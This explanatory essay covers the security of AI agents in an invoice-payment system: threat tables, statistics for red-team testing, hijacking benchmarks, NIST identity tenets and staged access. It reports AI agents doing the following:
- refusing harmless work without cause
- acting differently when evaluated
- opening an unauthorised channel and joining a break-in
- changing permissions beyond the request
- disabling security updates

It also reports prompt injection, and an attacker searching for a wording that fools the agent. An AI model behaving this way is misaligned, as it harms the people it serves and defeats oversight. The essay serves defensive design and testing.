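| Document parser | Mailbox, supplier records, payments | The text of one invoice | Weeks | At once if it tries the network; up to a week if it alters an amount |
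| Mail plugin | The same | The accounts mailbox | Weeks | Minutes, if it writes to an unapproved recipient |
| Supplier-database plugin | The same | Supplier records, and false answers to the invoice agent | Weeks | At the next payment, when the policy engine checks the record |
| Payments plugin | The same | Payments for which it holds a live token, possibly to a wrong account | Weeks | Up to a week |
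| Payment agent | Payments of any size the account allows | Payments that a clerk has released | Weeks | Minutes, when the system refuses a request |
| Stolen token | Everything the shared account can reach | Nothing, without the matching private key | Weeks | Minutes, from the failed attempt |
| Issuer's signing key | No such key | Everything | Not applicable | Up to an hour, if software compares the logs hourly |
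| Clerk | €20,000 at a time | €9,000 in seven days, to an approved supplier | Perhaps never | At the third payment |
| Administrator of the agents | Everything, including the logs | Changes that a reviewer accepts | Perhaps never | When the reviewer reads the change |

The estimate of "weeks" is based on the first sign of trouble being a complaint from an unpaid supplier. If a dishonest clerk has invented the supplier, there will be no complaint.

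The payments plugin's row shows a design mistake. The plugin is supposed to consult the policy engine just before each payment, but a hostile plugin would skip that step and could put a thief's account number on a payment it had permission to make. So the payment system itself has to consult the engine. A review of the engine's rules would not have found this mistake, because the rules are correct.

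The controls also created a new worst case, a compromise of the issuer's signing key, which is a reason to test the issuer first. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attack that a tester playing the clerk should try. The clerk submits a request on a Friday to a system that automatically approves any request left unanswered for two hours, and the payment goes out before anyone returns on Monday. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should refuse it.

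### How many attempts a claim needs

A rule in ordinary software gives the same answer every time, so testers can check it with cases at its boundaries. For a €5,000 limit, they might try €5,000 and €5,000.01, then a token meant for another plugin, then two simultaneous requests. A language model may ignore a hidden instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so testers need to repeat each test many times.

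Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Tries, none successful | Success rate that could still be true |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

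An agent that resists all 100 test attacks could still obey three hostile emails in every hundred. If one of the 100 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 4.7%. The company should then fix the weakness and run a new set of attacks, because passing the same 100 again would mostly show that the fix works on those 100.

The tries also have to be independent. A hundred copies of one email with different supplier names are closer to one try than to a hundred. An attacker who adapts breaks this assumption completely, because they don't pick their attempts at random.

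Suppose one wording in 1,000 fools the mail agent. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has about a 74% chance of finding none and correctly reporting a rate below 1%. An attacker with access to the same model can try 5,000 in private, which gives a 99% chance of finding one that works, and then send the company only that one. Real attackers do better than this random search because they vary the wordings that came closest. A useful test result for this kind of attacker describes who did the search, what they knew about the design, how long they spent and how far they got.

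The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Mixing realistic documents into ordinary work makes that less likely, but nobody can rule it out. This doesn't affect the assumed-breach results, because that test assumes the attack has already succeeded.

### What published benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks of agent hijacking measure how often an agent obeys text planted in something it reads. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests, the rates ranged from 0.4% to almost 50%, depending on the model. At 0.4%, a company that tried 100 attacks would see none succeed about two times in three, so a small test can make a model look immune.

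Tests of multi-agent systems measure whether agents make one another worse. Vaid scored how often agents copied a teammate's cheating, and Srinivasan and colleagues scored the safety of the program a team produced.

None of these scores covers the controls around the model. A company that put the worst model behind a strict policy engine might well lose less money than one that gave the best model a shared account. Most hijacking tests also use attacks written before the defence existed, and they leave out forged facts because these give the agent no instruction to obey.

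An agent that refused all work would score perfectly on a hijacking test, so a test also needs legitimate tasks. Okta, which sells identity software, saw an unnecessary refusal when it tested agents built on OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, one agent refused to explain a harmless token-storage process because it found the conversation suspicious, then reversed its refusal after a reminder that the information was public.

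Testing agents one at a time can't show whether they cooperate when they shouldn't. According to METR figures reported in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 went on to take part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The invoice company can make a more relevant benchmark from its own files. It could run 300 genuine old invoices and 300 with altered account numbers through the whole system, then report how many genuine ones the system paid and how many altered ones it stopped.

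### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

A company could also test its controls against a published security framework, if it knew which one covered the most threats. Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 frameworks in a paper they sent to NIST in response to a request for information. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats specific to multi-agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed the results. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories. Each framework got a score on a three-point scale for each threat, and the researchers expected an average of at least 2.

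OWASP's agentic security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and led for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led for development and operation. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, the tendency of an agent to act differently on the same input, with a mean score of 1.231 across all of them. Data leakage was second weakest, at 1.340. Five threats got no coverage from any framework.

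OWASP's leading score of 65.3% needs careful interpretation because the numbers fit a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33.3%. If so, OWASP's average is about 1.96, a little under halfway up the scale. That would also explain how it can score 65.3% when the paper reports that no framework covers the majority of any category.

The comparison favours frameworks that talk about agents because, by design, it excludes threats that a single model already faces. It also counts all threats equally, so an obscure trick with keyboard shortcuts in an approval window weighs as much as a stolen credential. A high score means that a document addresses a threat, but doesn't show that a company following the document will stop it. I would use the OWASP list to check that a test plan has no large gaps, then add cases for the two weakest categories, such as running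 the same invoice 50 times and looking for different outcomes.

### NIST's ten tenets as a checklist

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses the tenets into the requirements below, and reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the published standards, not NIST's assessment.

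| Requirement | What standards can do so far |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | SPIFFE and OAuth can do this now |
| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Possible inside one company; tokens record actors in different ways, and an outside service may see only the last agent |
| Access is minimal | Rich Authorization Requests can name one payment, if the receiving system reads the details; open-ended jobs remain hard to describe |
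| Access is temporary | Short-lived tokens do this now |
| Access is revocable | Incomplete; some services accept a cancelled token until it expires, and the shared-signals events don't cover delegation between agents |
| A person decides when the stakes rise | Systems can demand an approval, but no standard makes the approver notice a bad request |
| Permission is separate from what the agent decides to try | AuthZEN standardises the question to the policy engine; the company has to write the rules |
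| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | The methods are old and work well inside one company; matching two companies' logs takes an agreement |

NIST intends companies to combine the tenets and apply them according to risk. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and fixed access decisions together.

The project behind the tenets belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security designs with commercial products. NCCoE used its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask basic questions in February, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents, and received more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more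 mature place" when such a project starts, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration for software development teams. On 10 November, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists it as soliciting comments, which the centre now reviews as they arrive, with no deadline. The final product will be a practice guide with example builds. The invoice company shouldn't wait for it, since NIST points out that existing authorisation patterns can already handle many uses of agents.

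### Are identity controls enough?

People who work on agent security mostly agree that a model's own caution can't be the main defence. In Okta's tests, as SC Media describes them, one agent that was asked only to fill in a form for a fictitious business entered its whole store of passwords and keys in a visible field. Another handed over a refresh token and then warned that someone should revoke it. SC Media concludes that the solution is to control what the agent holds, because an agent can't reveal a secret it never received. Okta sells the products this argument favours, but that doesn't affect the reasoning.

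An agent can do harm with the access it legitimately has. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points to the gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what it should do. An employee may notice that a permitted action lies outside the job, but a company can't assume that an agent will. Harm can also occur without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop warned that identity monitoring may miss prompt injection altogether.

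How much this objection matters depends on how precisely the company can describe the permitted action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had asked it to. The article recommends authorizing the agent for only one confirmed request. The authorization record names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and a single action, and it expires if unused. An identical retry returns the first tracking number, so a lost reply doesn't create a second request.

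With authority that narrow, the eager assistant has almost nothing to misuse. A research assistant that reads whatever seems relevant needs much broader permission, which will cover some bad actions too, so the company also needs content checks and people to review the results. I think defining the task precisely is worth the effort for routine payments, though Desai is right that companies often grant more than a task needs because defining it is difficult.

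Parnes adds that identity controls also provide evidence, apart from any role in prevention. Logs of logins and tokens belong to the systems an agent acts on, so the agent didn't write them. NIST's October practices for incidents list monitoring of the model, the software around it, the host and the network, but leave out identity.

### The disagreement over high-risk work

The five governments behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. The Coalition for Secure AI instead specifies controls for high-risk uses such as payments.

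The agencies' reasons are that security tools for agents have gaps, the standards are immature, and linked agents can fail in ways that testing one part won't show. In their example, a small coordination flaw makes agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent then invents a result, others accept it, and one of those picks a malicious tool. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since removing a pointless step may carry less risk than automating it.

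That scenario is hypothetical, but there is real evidence for caution. NIST agrees that the standards are unfinished. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and he puts the true number above 80 by his own tally. About half reached an outside party. The incidents happened while the companies were training or evaluating their models, often for hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would misbehave. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an AI coding agent against about 30 targets. The attackers were running that agent, so the case is even weaker evidence about a company's own agents.

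Companies already use agents with sensitive data and important systems, and the Coalition for Secure AI takes this as its starting point. Advice to avoid such uses doesn't help companies that have ignored it, and the coalition argues that existing identity systems can provide much of the control. Its list of failures includes an invoice agent that, after a prompt injection, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments under a shared account. The argument that the coalition's controls would prevent this is based on reasoning about how they work. I know of no published comparison of fraud losses in companies that did and didn't apply them.

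Neither document supports letting an agent pay large invoices alone, since even the coalition's strictest category requires a person in the loop. They differ over whether an agent should be involved in the payment process at all. A company with one shared account, no policy engine and no assumed-breach test should follow the agencies' advice literally. For a company that has separate accounts and a policy engine, and has run an assumed-breach test, it seems reasonable to let agents prepare payments that a clerk releases, because the clerk and the policy engine can each stop a bad one.

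### Widening access in stages

The company can let an agent earn more access by collecting evidence at each stage. The thresholds below are examples.

| Stage | What the payment agent may do | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest payments while clerks pay by hand | 30 days, and 300 suggestions with no wrong amount or account |
| Prepare | Set up payments that a clerk releases | 3,000 payments with no agent error, counted before clerks correct anything; an assumed-breach test with a worst loss the company can accept |
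| Pay small sums | Pay established suppliers at the account on record, under a daily ceiling | A new decision by two people for each increase |

The 30-day period comes from guidance, described by Help Net Security, to collect at least that much normal activity before tuning the detection rules. According to the article, the riskiest agents are running while this data is being collected. Limiting the agent to proposing actions during that month removes most of the problem.

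The 300 and 3,000 come from the sample-size rule, so they limit the rate of ordinary errors to about 1% and 0.1%. At 50 invoices a working day, the second takes 12 weeks. Neither number says anything about an attacker, so the ceiling in the last stage should come from the assumed-breach test:

worst loss = daily ceiling × days until someone notices

If the company can bear a loss of €5,000 and checks its payments against suppliers' statements once a week, the agent's payment limit should be about €700 a day. With daily checks, the limit can be €5,000 a day for the same risk. Faster detection may therefore increase the agent's usefulness more than months of further testing.

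Under the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, the agent would stop before the last stage, and probably before the middle one. The guidance in Help Net Security's article is more permissive. It allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence is high, but high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score.

An agent can also gain access without anyone deciding to promote it. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, calls this "authority drift". It happens when an agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, when a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, or when nobody revisits a broad permission because the agent works. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, uses "identity drift" for the case where an agent's capabilities grow but its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update. A new model version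 has this effect, and the old test results then no longer describe the agent in use. The payment agent should therefore go back one stage whenever it gets a new model, plugin or set of instructions, and stay there until it passes the tests again.

Some permissions should stay with people at every stage. A change to a supplier's bank account is the clearest case, because one wrong change redirects every later payment, and each one would pass the policy engine's check against the record.
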